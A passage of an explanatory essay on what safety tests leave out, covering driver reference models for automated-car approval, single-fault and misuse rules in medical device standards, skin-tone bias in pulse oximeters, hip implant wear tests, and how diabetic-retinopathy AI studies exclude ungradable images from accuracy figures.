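| Strongest braking | 7.6 m/s² (0.774 g) | 4 m/s² for a possible risk, 6 m/s² for an imminent one |
| Increase in braking | full braking after 0.6 s | 12.65 m/s² per second |

The fixed-delay model either brakes fully or does nothing. Its delay is 1.15 seconds, however fast the other car moves sideways. A car that drifts over at 0.5 m/s has moved about 0.6 metres by the time the model brakes, and one that swerves at 1.5 m/s has moved 1.7 metres, about half a lane.

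The fuzzy model takes its name from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. It gives each situation two risk scores between 0 and 1, one for possible danger and one for imminent danger. While the imminent-danger score is zero, the model brakes at 4 m/s² times the possible-danger score. As the imminent-danger score rises above zero, braking increases from 4 towards 6 m/s².

For example, a car might be doing 30 m/s (108 km/h), with another car 90 metres ahead in the next lane doing 20 m/s. The slower car is drifting towards the first car's lane at 20 cm per second. Under the regulation's equations, the fuzzy model already brakes at about 2 m/s², because it allows for the other car moving over and then braking hard. The fixed-delay model would not brake until the gap was under 20 metres.

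The choice of model therefore greatly affects which crashes count as preventable. Alms and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Centre and the Technical University of Berlin, simulated a grid of cut-ins with different speeds, gaps and sideways speeds. At up to 60 km/h, the fixed-delay model crashed in 25% of them and the fuzzy model in 6%. A car that did only what the cut-in formula requires crashed in 15%. At 70 to 130 km/h, the three figures were 27%, 12% and 21%. These percentages don't estimate crash rates in real traffic, where most cut-ins are slow and leave plenty of room. But at low speed, an authority that relied on the fixed-delay model would excuse more than four times as many of the simulated crashes as one that relied on the fuzzy model.

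### How the models compare with real drivers

The fuzzy model comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas et al., 2022) compares it with the two models then in the regulation and one from industry. The other three models assume that a driver either does nothing or brakes fully. The JRC researchers found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable situations. They also found that the fuzzy model classified real traffic data best, which is why it went into the proposal to amend the regulation.

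The JRC was testing its own model, however, and the data came from everyday driving on German motorways, where emergencies are rare. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a US study that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving on public roads. In each, a slower car had cut in abruptly and the driver behind had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the movements of both cars, then replaced the driver's braking with each model's response.

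The fixed-delay model crashed in three events where human drivers had avoided a crash. It braked in 34 of the 38 events, and in 27 of those it braked later than the human had. The median delay relative to the human was half a second. In all three crashes, the other car had moved sideways quickly, the situation in which a fixed delay does the most harm.

In 14 of the 38 events, the cars would not have touched even if nobody had braked. Three of the other 24 ended in a crash, or 13%, which is a fairer figure than three in 38. With so few events, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%.

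The fuzzy model avoided every crash, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events. Across all of them, it braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier. In five events it braked more than two seconds earlier, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away.

Only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes, so studying near-crashes, in which the driver succeeded, favours the human drivers less than it might seem to. Olleja and colleagues also think the volunteers drove no better than average, and 66% of those in the sample were under 35, compared with 32% of US licence holders. A model of a competent and careful driver should therefore at least match these drivers.

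### What each error does to the scope

If the driver model used to set a test's scope brakes too late, the scope is too small. Crashes that ordinary drivers avoid then count as unpreventable, and the regulation allows an automated car to have them.

A model that brakes too early makes the scope too large by the standard of human ability. Olleja and colleagues imagine a car that wanders slightly within its lane and, a second or two later, darts across. The fuzzy model might slow at the first movement and so avoid a crash that a careful human could not. They consider a requirement based on this response unnecessarily strict, and warn that cars built to match it might annoy their users and endanger the traffic around them.

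The model that brakes too late is the more serious problem because it permits avoidable crashes, while the one that brakes too early requires the car to do better than a human driver, which may well be possible. The models also only classify situations as preventable or unpreventable, and the car does not have to brake when the model does. Needless braking is still a reasonable worry, because braking early is an easy way for a manufacturer to meet a strict requirement.

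The same classification is now used outside vehicle approval. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses the fuzzy model, with the regulation's parameters, to determine who is responsible for a crash in a test, so an error in the model would also affect who is held responsible.

### Crashes that only steering would avoid

The validation study also excluded events. An earlier project had the resources to review only 209 of the 685 events, and kept 51. It removed events with distracted drivers, very slow traffic or more than slight bends, among other things, and no full record exists of how many events it removed for each reason. Olleja and colleagues dropped another 13 because the video was poor, part of the other car was hidden or the start of braking was unclear, which left 38.

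It had also removed events in which the driver steered instead of braking, since neither model can steer. That was sensible for comparing braking times, but it means the study cannot show how often steering lets real drivers avoid a crash that both models would classify as unpreventable.

The regulation permits an automated car to swerve in an emergency, under strict conditions, but the hypothetical human drivers it uses for comparison can only brake. It therefore counts a crash as unpreventable if a human could have avoided it only by steering.

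Steering has the greatest advantage over braking when the difference in speed is large. The time needed to avoid a crash by braking grows in proportion to that difference, while the time needed to avoid it by steering depends mostly on how far the car must move sideways. Suppose that steering takes 1.5 seconds. At a difference of 10 m/s, braking at 6 m/s² requires a time to collision of only 0.8 seconds, so braking is the better option. At 30 m/s, braking requires 2.5 seconds, so a driver with 2 seconds left could avoid the crash only by steering, and only if the next lane was free.

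In *Towards Bi‐Dimensional driver models for automated driving system safety requirements*, JRC researchers Donà, Mattas and Ciuffo (2023) validated a model of how a car moves during an evasive lane change. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026) then added evasive lane changes to one of the regulation's reference models, which made the benchmark more demanding, especially at large speed differences. The UN would have to amend the regulation for this to change which crashes count as preventable.

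### Exclusion by declaration

The manufacturer can narrow the scope further by declaring an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions it designed the system for, including roads, speeds and weather. The regulation sets the outer limits, such as the type of road and the top speed. The authority then chooses test scenarios that fit the declaration and runs them in conditions that allow the system to be switched on.

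Declaring heavy rain outside an automated system's operating conditions differs from leaving it out of a car rating. People still drive a rated car in heavy rain, but an automated system must not start outside its declared conditions. Those cases are not part of the excluded share e in the earlier formula for the overall success rate, because a person is driving. Such an exclusion can be sound, and it is often the responsible choice.

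The exclusion works less well when conditions change during the drive. If the car runs into a downpour or a stretch with no lane markings, the system must prompt the driver to take over and must keep driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the system normally waits at least 10 seconds before it begins a controlled stop. If the car is travelling at 130 km/h and does not slow down, it covers 361 metres in that time, in conditions its maker did not design it for. The exclusion therefore depends on how well the car detects the change, and authorities must check some scenarios at the boundary of the conditions it was designed for.

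The regulation also lists situations that may or may not belong to a system's domain, including traffic lights, faded lane markings, a wrong-way driver, and a pedestrian crossing in front of a car travelling faster than 60 km/h. The authority assesses these if it considers the assessment justified. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2020) summarises a proposal to clarify the text, under which the manufacturer would explain either why the system will not need to handle the situation or what the system will do.

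It is reasonable to exclude traffic lights, which do not appear suddenly on a motorway, but much less reasonable to exclude wrong-way drivers or pedestrians, who can appear there even if they are declared out of scope. For a wrong-way driver, the regulation requires only strategies to reduce the effects of a collision.

### Should a human driver be the yardstick?

A regulation has to limit which crashes it requires an automated car to avoid. If a slow car swerves in two metres ahead of a fast one, no system can avoid hitting it, and a rule that demanded avoidance would keep every automated car off the road. A human driver's ability is a natural limit, since a human would otherwise be driving. Weber, Eckstein and colleagues make the related point in *Towards Modeling Driver Performance Within Crash-Relevant Scenarios as Virtual Reference* that automated driving needs acceptable proof that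 it lowers the risk compared with today's human traffic.

A simulated human is also convenient because it gives the same result every time and works for any combination of speeds and gaps. A manufacturer can therefore work out in advance what its car must do. The code for the fuzzy model is public.

The main objection is that a machine does not share human limits. At a speed difference of 10 m/s, each tenth of a second of delay adds a metre to the gap a car needs. A system that reacts half a second faster than the model could therefore avoid a crash when a car cuts in up to five metres closer than the model can handle, but that crash would still count as unpreventable. The drafters noted in the regulation that some crashes "unpreventable" by human standards may be preventable for the system.

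The general duty also requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another, and it does not mention a human. But this requirement is hard to enforce. In the unavoidable range, the authority mainly checks whether the system follows its control strategy, and may accept documents instead of a test, so a car that could have stopped but did not might easily pass.

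It is also unclear which human driver should be the benchmark and which measure to compare. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* notes that the comparison could use crash statistics, rule violations or changes in traffic flow. A system might have fewer crashes than people overall and still crash in cut-ins where people would not. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to show that risk does not increase overall or in any safety-relevant scenario, although the authority only spot-checks the argument.

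The alternative is to measure systems against what is physically possible. Solin, in a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, investigated what proportion of cut-in crashes braking alone could in theory avoid, and compared the two reference models and an automated driving function with that limit. This approach removes the guesswork about human reactions, but a perfect driver in a simulation can brake for only the cars that are about to cut in. A real system cannot identify those cars in advance, so someone still has to decide how early it should have recognized the danger.

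A regulator could use both, with the human driver as the minimum for approval and the physical limit as the top of a scale. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) ran cut-in tests and found that the fuzzy model can sort preventable cases by difficulty. Publishing results for the hardest cases would give manufacturers a reason to exceed the minimum, which a pass alone does not.

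## Which patients, faults and uses do medical device standards not test?

A medical device mainly has to cope with its intended use, whereas an automated car has to cope with anything that happens on the motorway except crashes that count as unpreventable. The manufacturer defines the intended use by stating what the device is for, which patients it suits and who may operate it. Even within that use, the standard tests leave out some combinations of faults, some user actions, some patients and some ways of fitting the device.

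### One fault at a time

In an incubator for newborn babies, a controller keeps the heater at the right temperature, and a separate cut-out switches the heater off if the air gets too hot. The cut-out protects the baby if the controller sticks, but nothing protects the baby if both have failed.

IEC 60601-1, the main safety standard for electrical medical equipment, requires a device to be "single fault safe". IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2005) defines a single fault condition as one in which a single means of reducing a risk is defective or a single abnormal condition is present. The laboratory therefore introduces one fault at a time, such as a short circuit across a layer of insulation, and checks that no unacceptable risk follows. It does not normally introduce two independent faults together.

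The standard divides faults into three classes by probability:

1. Some are so remote that the laboratory can ignore them. The failure of reinforced insulation is one.
2. Some are likely enough to test, but only one at a time.
3. Some are so likely, so unpredictable or so hard to detect that they count as the device's normal condition. The laboratory has to consider these together as well as separately.

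If one fault causes another, the two count as a single fault.

The argument for leaving out double faults is that they are rare. Suppose the controller and the cut-out each have an independent 1% chance of failing in any year. If the controller fails first, the cut-out turns off the heater and the staff notice that the incubator is cold. The reverse order is dangerous because a broken cut-out has no visible effect until the controller fails too.

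Let λ be the yearly failure rate of each part, I the time between checks of the cut-out in years, and T the incubator's life in years. The chance that both parts fail between two checks is about (λI)², and in half of those cases the cut-out fails first. There are T/I such intervals, so the chance of a dangerous double failure over the incubator's life is about

λ²IT/2

With an invented failure rate of 1% and a life of ten years, the results are:

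| Check of the cut-out | Chance over ten years | Expected cases among 10,000 incubators |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 in 200 | 50 |
| Once a year | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| Every day, by a self-test | 1 in 730,000 | 0.01 |

The parts are the same in every row, so whether a double fault is negligible depends on how soon someone finds the first one. Under IEC guidance, a double fault is negligible if the first fault triggers a protective device, gives the operator an unmistakable signal, or is found by inspections that are frequent compared with the expected rate of faults.

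The calculation also assumes the two parts fail independently. The Johner Institute, a consultancy that advises device manufacturers, gives the example of someone pouring water over a device and disabling its control and protection systems together. Suppose 1% of controller failures have a cause that also disables the cut-out. Over ten years, the chance of losing both is 10 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. That is more than 700 times the figure for daily self-tests, and checking the cut-out more often would not reduce that chance.

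Adding a second copy of the same part doesn't protect against a design error. The Johner Institute points out that two identical channels protect against random failures such as ageing, but a software bug will be in both.

The manufacturer's safety analysis of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, put probabilities on hardware failures but left out remaining programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. Earlier models had independent hardware interlocks to stop the beam if the machine was set up wrongly, but the Therac-25 relied much more on software, both to set up the beam and to check it. Between 1985 and 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died.

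Testing every pair of faults would be a poor remedy, because a device with 200 components that can fail has 19,900 pairs, most of them harmless or extremely unlikely. Under the standard, the risk analysis instead determines which combinations the laboratory should test, and IEC acknowledges in its guidance that single-fault safety may not be enough where the possible harm is severe. The exclusion is therefore sound for an incubator that detects its own faults and whose two safeguards would not both fail from the same cause. A laboratory can easily check detection by breaking the cut-out and seeing whether an alarm sounds. Checking that the safeguards are independent is harder, because someone first has to think of what could make both fail.

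### Who decides which misuse is foreseeable?

IEC 62366-1, the standard on the usability of medical devices, distinguishes "use error" from "abnormal use". A nurse who means to press "stop" but presses the similar button beside it makes a use error. The standard still counts this as normal use, so the manufacturer has to look for such errors and test the design with representative users. The usability tests need not cover abnormal use, such as a technician deliberately bypassing a safety interlock.

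A use is abnormal only if it is intentional and the manufacturer has no further reasonable way to control its risk through the user interface. Hospital staff, for example, often silence alarms on purpose because too many are false. If better alarm settings would prevent this, the manufacturer cannot properly call it abnormal use.

ISO 14971, the general standard on risk management for medical devices, uses the wider category of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This covers use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, whether deliberate or accidental. A deliberate act can therefore fall outside the usability tests and still belong in the risk analysis.

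IEC gives the example of a fuse held in a removable cap. If the cap comes off without the fuse, the operator may try to pull the fuse out by hand, or may push in a new one without first putting it in the cap. IEC regards both as reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the designer has to consider which live parts the operator's fingers could reach.

The manufacturer decides, at least at first, which misuse is foreseeable as part of its own risk analysis. IEC's guidance treats it as the expert on its device and the device's hazards. The manufacturer also sets the policy for how much risk is acceptable. An assessor can inspect the file and may question a gap, but much of the inspection is checking that the manufacturer followed a proper process and met its own policy.

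It makes sense for the manufacturer to decide which misuses to recognise, because nobody else knows a new device as well. But the manufacturer has to pay for design changes and further tests for every misuse it recognises, which gives it an incentive to blame the user instead.

For decades, feeding tubes, intravenous lines and other hospital tubing used the same small connector. Staff occasionally joined the wrong two tubes, and some patients died after liquid food entered a vein. The shared connector made this mistake possible, and people working quickly among many similar tubes were bound to make it sometimes, but it was easy to blame each case on one person's carelessness. From 2010, ISO published a series of standards for connectors that do not fit one another, which removes much of the opportunity for the mistake.

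### How laboratories validate a pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin absorbs the two differently depending on whether it is carrying oxygen, and the device converts the ratio of the two absorptions into a percentage using a curve that its manufacturer derived from measurements on volunteers. Skin pigment also absorbs more of the red light than the infrared.

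Researchers validate an oximeter by giving healthy volunteers air with less and less oxygen and comparing the device's readings with measurements of blood from an artery. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* (Barker and Wilson, 2022) reports results from 75 Black and white volunteers whose arterial saturation was lowered this way from 100% to 70%. The average error was −0.20 percentage points for Black volunteers and −0.05 for white ones, a trivial difference. Barker and Wilson are both executives at Masimo, which makes the oximeter, and the company says it designed the device using nearly equal numbers of dark-skinned and light-skinned people.

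The usual summary of accuracy is the root-mean-square error, √(b² + s²), where b is the average error and s is the standard deviation of the errors. For Barker and Wilson's Black volunteers, s was 1.40, which gives a root-mean-square error of 1.4 percentage points.

The FDA's 2013 guidance recommended a study of at least ten healthy volunteers with a range of skin pigmentation, including at least two "darkly pigmented" people or 15% of the group, whichever was larger. For an ordinary finger clip, the root-mean-square error over all readings was to be no more than 3 points.

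An overall limit provides little protection for a small group. Suppose that the error is 2 points for eight light-skinned volunteers and x for two dark-skinned ones, and that each person contributes the same number of readings. The device just passes if

0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × x² = 3²

which gives x = 5.4. A device whose typical error was nearly three times as large in dark-skinned volunteers could therefore pass. The guidance put these volunteers in the test but gave their results little weight.

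The guidance was also only a recommendation. Sleep Review describes an analysis in *JAMA* of the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears an oximeter for sale. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour, compared with 4.1% before the guidance. Some manufacturers may have tested dark-skinned volunteers without mentioning it, so the figures do not show how many followed the advice, but a hospital reading a summary usually could not tell whether such testing had been done.

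### What hospital records showed

In 2020, researchers compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples from two groups of hospital patients. One group was adults receiving extra oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital between January and July 2020, and the other was intensive care patients at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Each reading was taken within ten minutes of the blood sample it was compared with.

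The researchers counted how often oximeter readings of 92% to 96%, which most doctors would find acceptable, came from patients whose arterial saturation was really below 88%. Doctors call this occult hypoxaemia, a lack of oxygen that the oximeter has missed.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

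The Michigan oximeters missed 88 cases among the Black patients' readings, but would have missed about 27 at the white patients' rate. Adjusting for age, sex and the state of the patients' circulation barely changed the result. Pooling all the patients would have hidden the difference, because the overall Michigan rate was 5.3%, much closer to the rate for white patients, who supplied most of the readings.

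These percentages do not apply to everyone who wears an oximeter. Doctors take arterial blood mainly from patients they are worried about, and a patient's oxygen can change in ten minutes. Both problems affect the absolute rates more than the comparison between races, unless the problems themselves differ by race. The records also contained self-reported race, which is a crude substitute for skin colour.

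Later studies found the same pattern elsewhere. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* reports it in the general wards of US veterans' hospitals. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, the rate of occult hypoxaemia was 9.6% for Black children and 5.8% for white children.

The effect on patients' health is less certain. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review, concludes that occult hypoxaemia is likely more common among Black patients and that patients who have it fare worse. But it finds the evidence insufficient for firm conclusions about racial differences in the resulting harm, because the studies are few and measure different outcomes.

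The Masimo laboratory study may have found almost no difference, while the hospital studies found a large one, because Masimo's device is better than the mixture of devices in hospitals. Another possible explanation is that healthy volunteers with warm, still hands are easy to measure, and that pigment matters more when poor circulation has already weakened the signal. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes a large dataset from patients in surgery, in which the errors had a standard deviation of 9.1 points for Black patients and 6.3 for white patients, though the average errors were only 0.8 points apart. Part of that spread surely comes from the timing of the blood samples, but the spread is far larger than the 1.4 points in the laboratory, and a wide spread produces dangerous misses even when the average is nearly right.

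Researchers would have to test the same oximeter on sick patients and healthy volunteers, measure everyone's skin colour, and take each blood sample at the same time as the reading to separate the explanations. If the gap appeared only in the sick patients, the main problem would be the choice of volunteers.

### The 2025 draft and its status

The first reports of poor pulse oximeter performance in people with darker skin are nearly 40 years old, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The FDA warned the public about the problem in 2021 and proposed new recommendations in a January 2025 draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*.

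MedTech Dive, an industry news site, reports that the draft calls for at least 150 participants, spread across three groups by skin tone. Researchers would match each participant's skin by eye to the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone scale. They would also use a colour meter to measure the skin's lightness (L) and yellowness (b), then calculate its individual typology angle as arctan((L − 50)/b). A lightness of 60 and a yellowness of 15 give an angle of 34°, while darker skin with a lightness of 35 and the same yellowness gives −45°. The angle does not depend on the observer's eye or on the race a participant reports.

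The larger numbers would make bias easier to detect. Suppose the oximeter's average error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With two dark-skinned volunteers, the estimate of the group's average error is uncertain by about 1.1 points (1.5/√2). With 50, the uncertainty is 0.2 points, small enough to reveal a bias of one point.

According to the FDA, a manufacturer that demonstrated comparable performance in a new submission could say so prominently on the label. Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare* reports that the agency promised a review within 30 days for an existing oximeter that needs only new data and a new label.

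The draft does not apply to oximeters sold for general wellness, sport or aviation, which the FDA does not review before sale. A person with pneumonia at home may well buy one and rely on it, since it clips on the finger and displays oxygen saturation as a percentage, as a medical oximeter does. The seller's statement of intended use excludes that person from the test.

In a commentary summarised by Medical Brief, Michael Lipnick and other researchers called the draft a great step forward but warned of unintended consequences if the FDA did not refine it. One could be cost, since a study of 150 people is far more expensive than a study of ten. Even with more volunteers of every skin tone, the test would still leave out poor circulation if they were all healthy.

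The draft is still not in force, so the 2013 recommendations stand until it is finalised. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed pulse oximeters only under "Under Construction", outside both priority lists. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising the guidance has since become a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

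Some manufacturers already test across a range of skin tones. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports a root-mean-square error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. This overall figure limits the error for any large group, because a group that supplies a share w of the readings cannot have an error greater than the overall error divided by √w. A group that supplied a third of Philips's readings could have an error of at most 2.8 points. If a device just meets the limit of 3 and is tested with the 2013 minimum of two volunteers in ten, the error for those two could be as high as 6.7 points.

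### Blood pressure monitors name their missing patients

Standards for automatic blood pressure monitors are more explicit about unusual patients. A monitor inflates a cuff around the arm and senses small pulses in the cuff as it deflates. It then estimates blood pressure from the pattern of pulses, using a formula that the manufacturer fitted to earlier patients. The formula can be inaccurate for someone whose arteries or heartbeat behave differently from theirs.

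Under ISO 81060-2, the usual validation study for a blood pressure monitor has at least 85 participants. Trained observers listen to the artery with a stethoscope while the monitor takes readings. The monitor's average error must be no more than 5 mmHg (millimetres of mercury), with a standard deviation of no more than 8 mmHg.

Passing that study does not validate the monitor for pregnant women or young children. To claim accuracy in pregnancy, a manufacturer needs data from pregnant women, including women with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in which blood pressure rises. Many automatic monitors read too low in pre-eclampsia, so a woman who needs urgent treatment may get a reading that looks safe. The manufacturer also needs separate data from young children, because their arms are smaller and their blood pressure is lower.

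Irregular heartbeat is a harder problem because it makes the reference readings less reliable. In atrial fibrillation, the heart's upper chambers beat chaotically and blood pressure changes from one beat to the next, so the observers' own readings vary too. Leaving these patients out of the general study gives a clearer result for everyone else, and a separate study can take more readings from each patient with the condition.

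This exclusion is better than the one in the oximeter tests, because a doctor can ask whether a monitor has passed the study for pregnancy. But manufacturers only have to run that study if they want to claim the monitor is validated for pregnancy, and a pregnant woman who buys one at a pharmacy may not ask because she assumes that "clinically validated" includes her.

### Hip implants in the wrong position

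An artificial hip has a ball that turns inside a cup. In the 2000s, many surgeons chose implants in which both were metal, partly because metal seemed to wear slowly and might last longer in younger patients. Manufacturers measured the wear in a simulator, which presses the ball into the cup and rocks it through a walking motion. The standard test runs for five million cycles, which engineers usually count as roughly five years of walking.

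The simulator held the cup at a favourable angle, so that the ball pressed well inside it and a thin film of fluid kept the surfaces apart. Surgeons aim for this angle, but they work through an incision on a patient whose pelvis may tilt, and some cups end up ten degrees or more from the target. If the cup is too steep, the ball presses on the rim, which shrinks the contact area and breaks down the fluid film, so the metal wears much faster. Particles of cobalt and chromium get into the surrounding tissue and can destroy it.

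The ASR hip, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, had an unusually shallow cup, which left less room for error. DePuy at first blamed early failures on surgeons' technique. It recalled the implant in August 2010, after data from the joint registry for England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight had needed another operation within five years. By then, surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide.

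If one cup in five were badly placed, and 40% of those failed compared with 5% of the rest, the earlier formula for the overall success rate would give a failure rate of 12% for all implants. A perfect simulation of well-placed cups would predict 5%. Some well-placed ASR cups also failed, and the version for total hip replacement could also shed metal where the ball joined the stem.

In 2018, eight years after the recall, ISO published ISO 14242-4, a test for edge loading. The test puts the cup at a steep angle and shifts the parts out of alignment so that the ball runs against the rim. Engineers can therefore use much the same equipment to simulate a badly placed implant as a well-placed one.

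### Does the case for narrow validation hold up?

The ethical argument for some of these exclusions is strong, since nobody should lower the oxygen of a patient with pneumonia to 70% to test an oximeter. But that argument doesn't justify testing so few healthy volunteers with dark skin, who face the same risk as those with light skin. It doesn't rule out hospital data either, since doctors had already taken the blood samples in the 2020 comparison for the patients' own care. For the hip implants, the harder test was the better choice ethically, because testing a steep cup in a simulator harms nobody.

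Narrow tests also give less variable measurements. The standard deviations for Black participants above were 1.4 points in the laboratory and 9.1 in surgery, so a study in surgery would need about 42 times as many readings to measure an average error equally precisely. That is a good reason to start in the laboratory, but it doesn't justify testing only there, because hospitals produce readings in large numbers. The 2020 comparison had more than 48,000 pairs from existing records.

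A requirement to study every kind of patient before sale would keep useful devices from people who need them, and the oximeter has been useful to patients of every skin colour. Selling first and checking later is reasonable if the check comes quickly and someone acts on it. Registry data revealed the ASR's problems within several years, but nearly four decades passed between the first reports about oximeters and the 2025 draft. Skipping a test can also save little time. Five million cycles take 58 days at one cycle per second, so a second simulator run with the cup at a steep angle would have added about two months.

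## What happens to scans that a diagnostic AI cannot read?

A device study can also exclude patients from its results after testing them. This often happens with AI systems that screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. The disease can cause blindness, and treatment works best before symptoms appear, so people with diabetes need regular checks. A nurse photographs both retinas, and the software reports disease, no disease, or an image too poor to read ("ungradable"). Many studies calculate accuracy using only the first two results.

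Studies of diagnostic AI usually report sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears.

### One set of results, three pairs of figures

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease:

| Result | With disease | Without disease |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 80 | 80 |
| No disease | 10 | 730 |
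| Ungradable | 10 | 90 |

The accuracy depends on what happens to the 100 people in the last row:

| Ungradable patients are | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| left out of the calculation | 80/90 = 88.9% | 730/810 = 90.1% |
| sent home as if healthy | 80/100 = 80% | 820/900 = 91.1% |
| all referred to a specialist | 90/100 = 90% | 730/900 = 81.1% |

A study can leave out people whose scans the AI cannot read, but a clinic has to either refer them or send them home. The first pair of figures therefore describes neither policy. Its sensitivity is nearly right for a clinic that refers all of them, and its specificity is nearly right for one that refers none, but no clinic can do both. Referring all of them raises the number of people sent to specialists from 160 to 260 and lowers the share of those referred who have the disease from 50% to 35%.

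Leaving out people whose images were rejected also rewards a manufacturer for rejecting more images. Suppose a stricter quality threshold rejects the images of another ten people with the disease, of whom the software would have detected five and missed five. The published sensitivity rises from 88.9% (80 of 90) to 93.8% (75 of 80), although the software now detects five fewer people.

### The trial behind the first autonomous system

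In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could make a diagnosis without a clinician checking the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the study behind that decision. The manufacturer, IDx, funded the study, but an outside firm kept the results from the company until the data were final.

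Ten US primary care sites enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. If the software rejected three attempts, they widened the patient's pupils with drops and tried up to three more times. Professional photographers then took wider images of the same eyes, and experts graded those images to provide the reference.

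Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 40 had no complete expert grade and another 33 had images the software could not read. The headline sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% are based on the other 819 people, after statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, the software correctly classified 173 of the 198 people with the disease and 556 of the 621 without it.

Ten of the 33 people with unreadable images had the disease. Adding all 33 back to the raw counts gives:

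| The 33 unreadable patients are | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| left out | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| sent home | 83.2% | 89.9% |
| referred | 88.0% | 86.3% |

The trial's goals were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, so the system would have missed the sensitivity goal if clinics sent patients with no result home. But in its decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *IDx-DR*, the FDA warns that these patients may have sight-threatening disease and says that clinics should always retest or refer them immediately. If clinics comply, the system meets both goals, and leaving out the 33 patients with no result mainly made specificity look about three percentage points better than it was.

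Abràmoff and colleagues also published a "worst case", with a sensitivity of 80.7% and a specificity of 89.8%. It assumes that the software was wrong about all 40 people without an expert grade, but still leaves out the 33 whose images it could not read. (One passage in the FDA summary counts 38 unreadable patients and 35 without a grade. That would make the specificity 85.7% if clinics referred them all.)

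Nearly half (48%) of the 73 people missing from the headline figures had a cloudy lens or one that the experts could not assess, compared with 10% of the others. They were also more often 65 or older (48% against 31%) and more often Black (47% against 28%). Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a direct comparison of those two shares suggests that chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 1,000 trials.

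A smaller study of repeatability also dropped unreadable images. Staff photographed 24 people ten times each, and the software rejected five of one person's ten sets. The analysts removed those five and found 99.6% agreement among the remaining 235 sets. If the five count as disagreements, the figure is 97.5%. The difference is small, but the test is not repeatable for a patient whose images are readable only half the time.

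### Google's system in Thai clinics

When Google tested its retinopathy software in Thailand, the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses had been sending photographs to specialists elsewhere and waiting up to ten weeks for an answer. The software could in principle give an answer in ten minutes.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the system, which screens for diabetic retinopathy, rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to refuse poor ones, but the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. A later review, Retinal Physician's *AI screening for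 diabetic retinopathy*, puts the rejected share in Thailand at 8% to 39%.

Patients whose images the AI rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected image, and they sometimes wasted time retaking or editing it.

Thailand wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, or 2.7 million people. If a fifth of them had to see a specialist because of a poor photograph, specialists would have 540,000 extra visits a year, or 2,700 each. Referring everyone with a poor photograph would undo much of the benefit of automated screening, even though it is the safe policy in principle.

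*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the researchers changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began to review ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records, which replaced automatic referral. Clinics could now follow up without making every such patient travel, but the reviews took some of the specialist time the software was meant to save.

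### What recent studies leave out

Poor images are still common. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined Google's system for grading retinopathy, which has screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. In a random sample of 4,537 images, one per patient, the software could not grade 20.9%, while expert graders could not grade 13.1%. The software therefore rejected at least 351 images that the experts could read. It rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people, possibly because older people have more cataracts and pupils that widen less.

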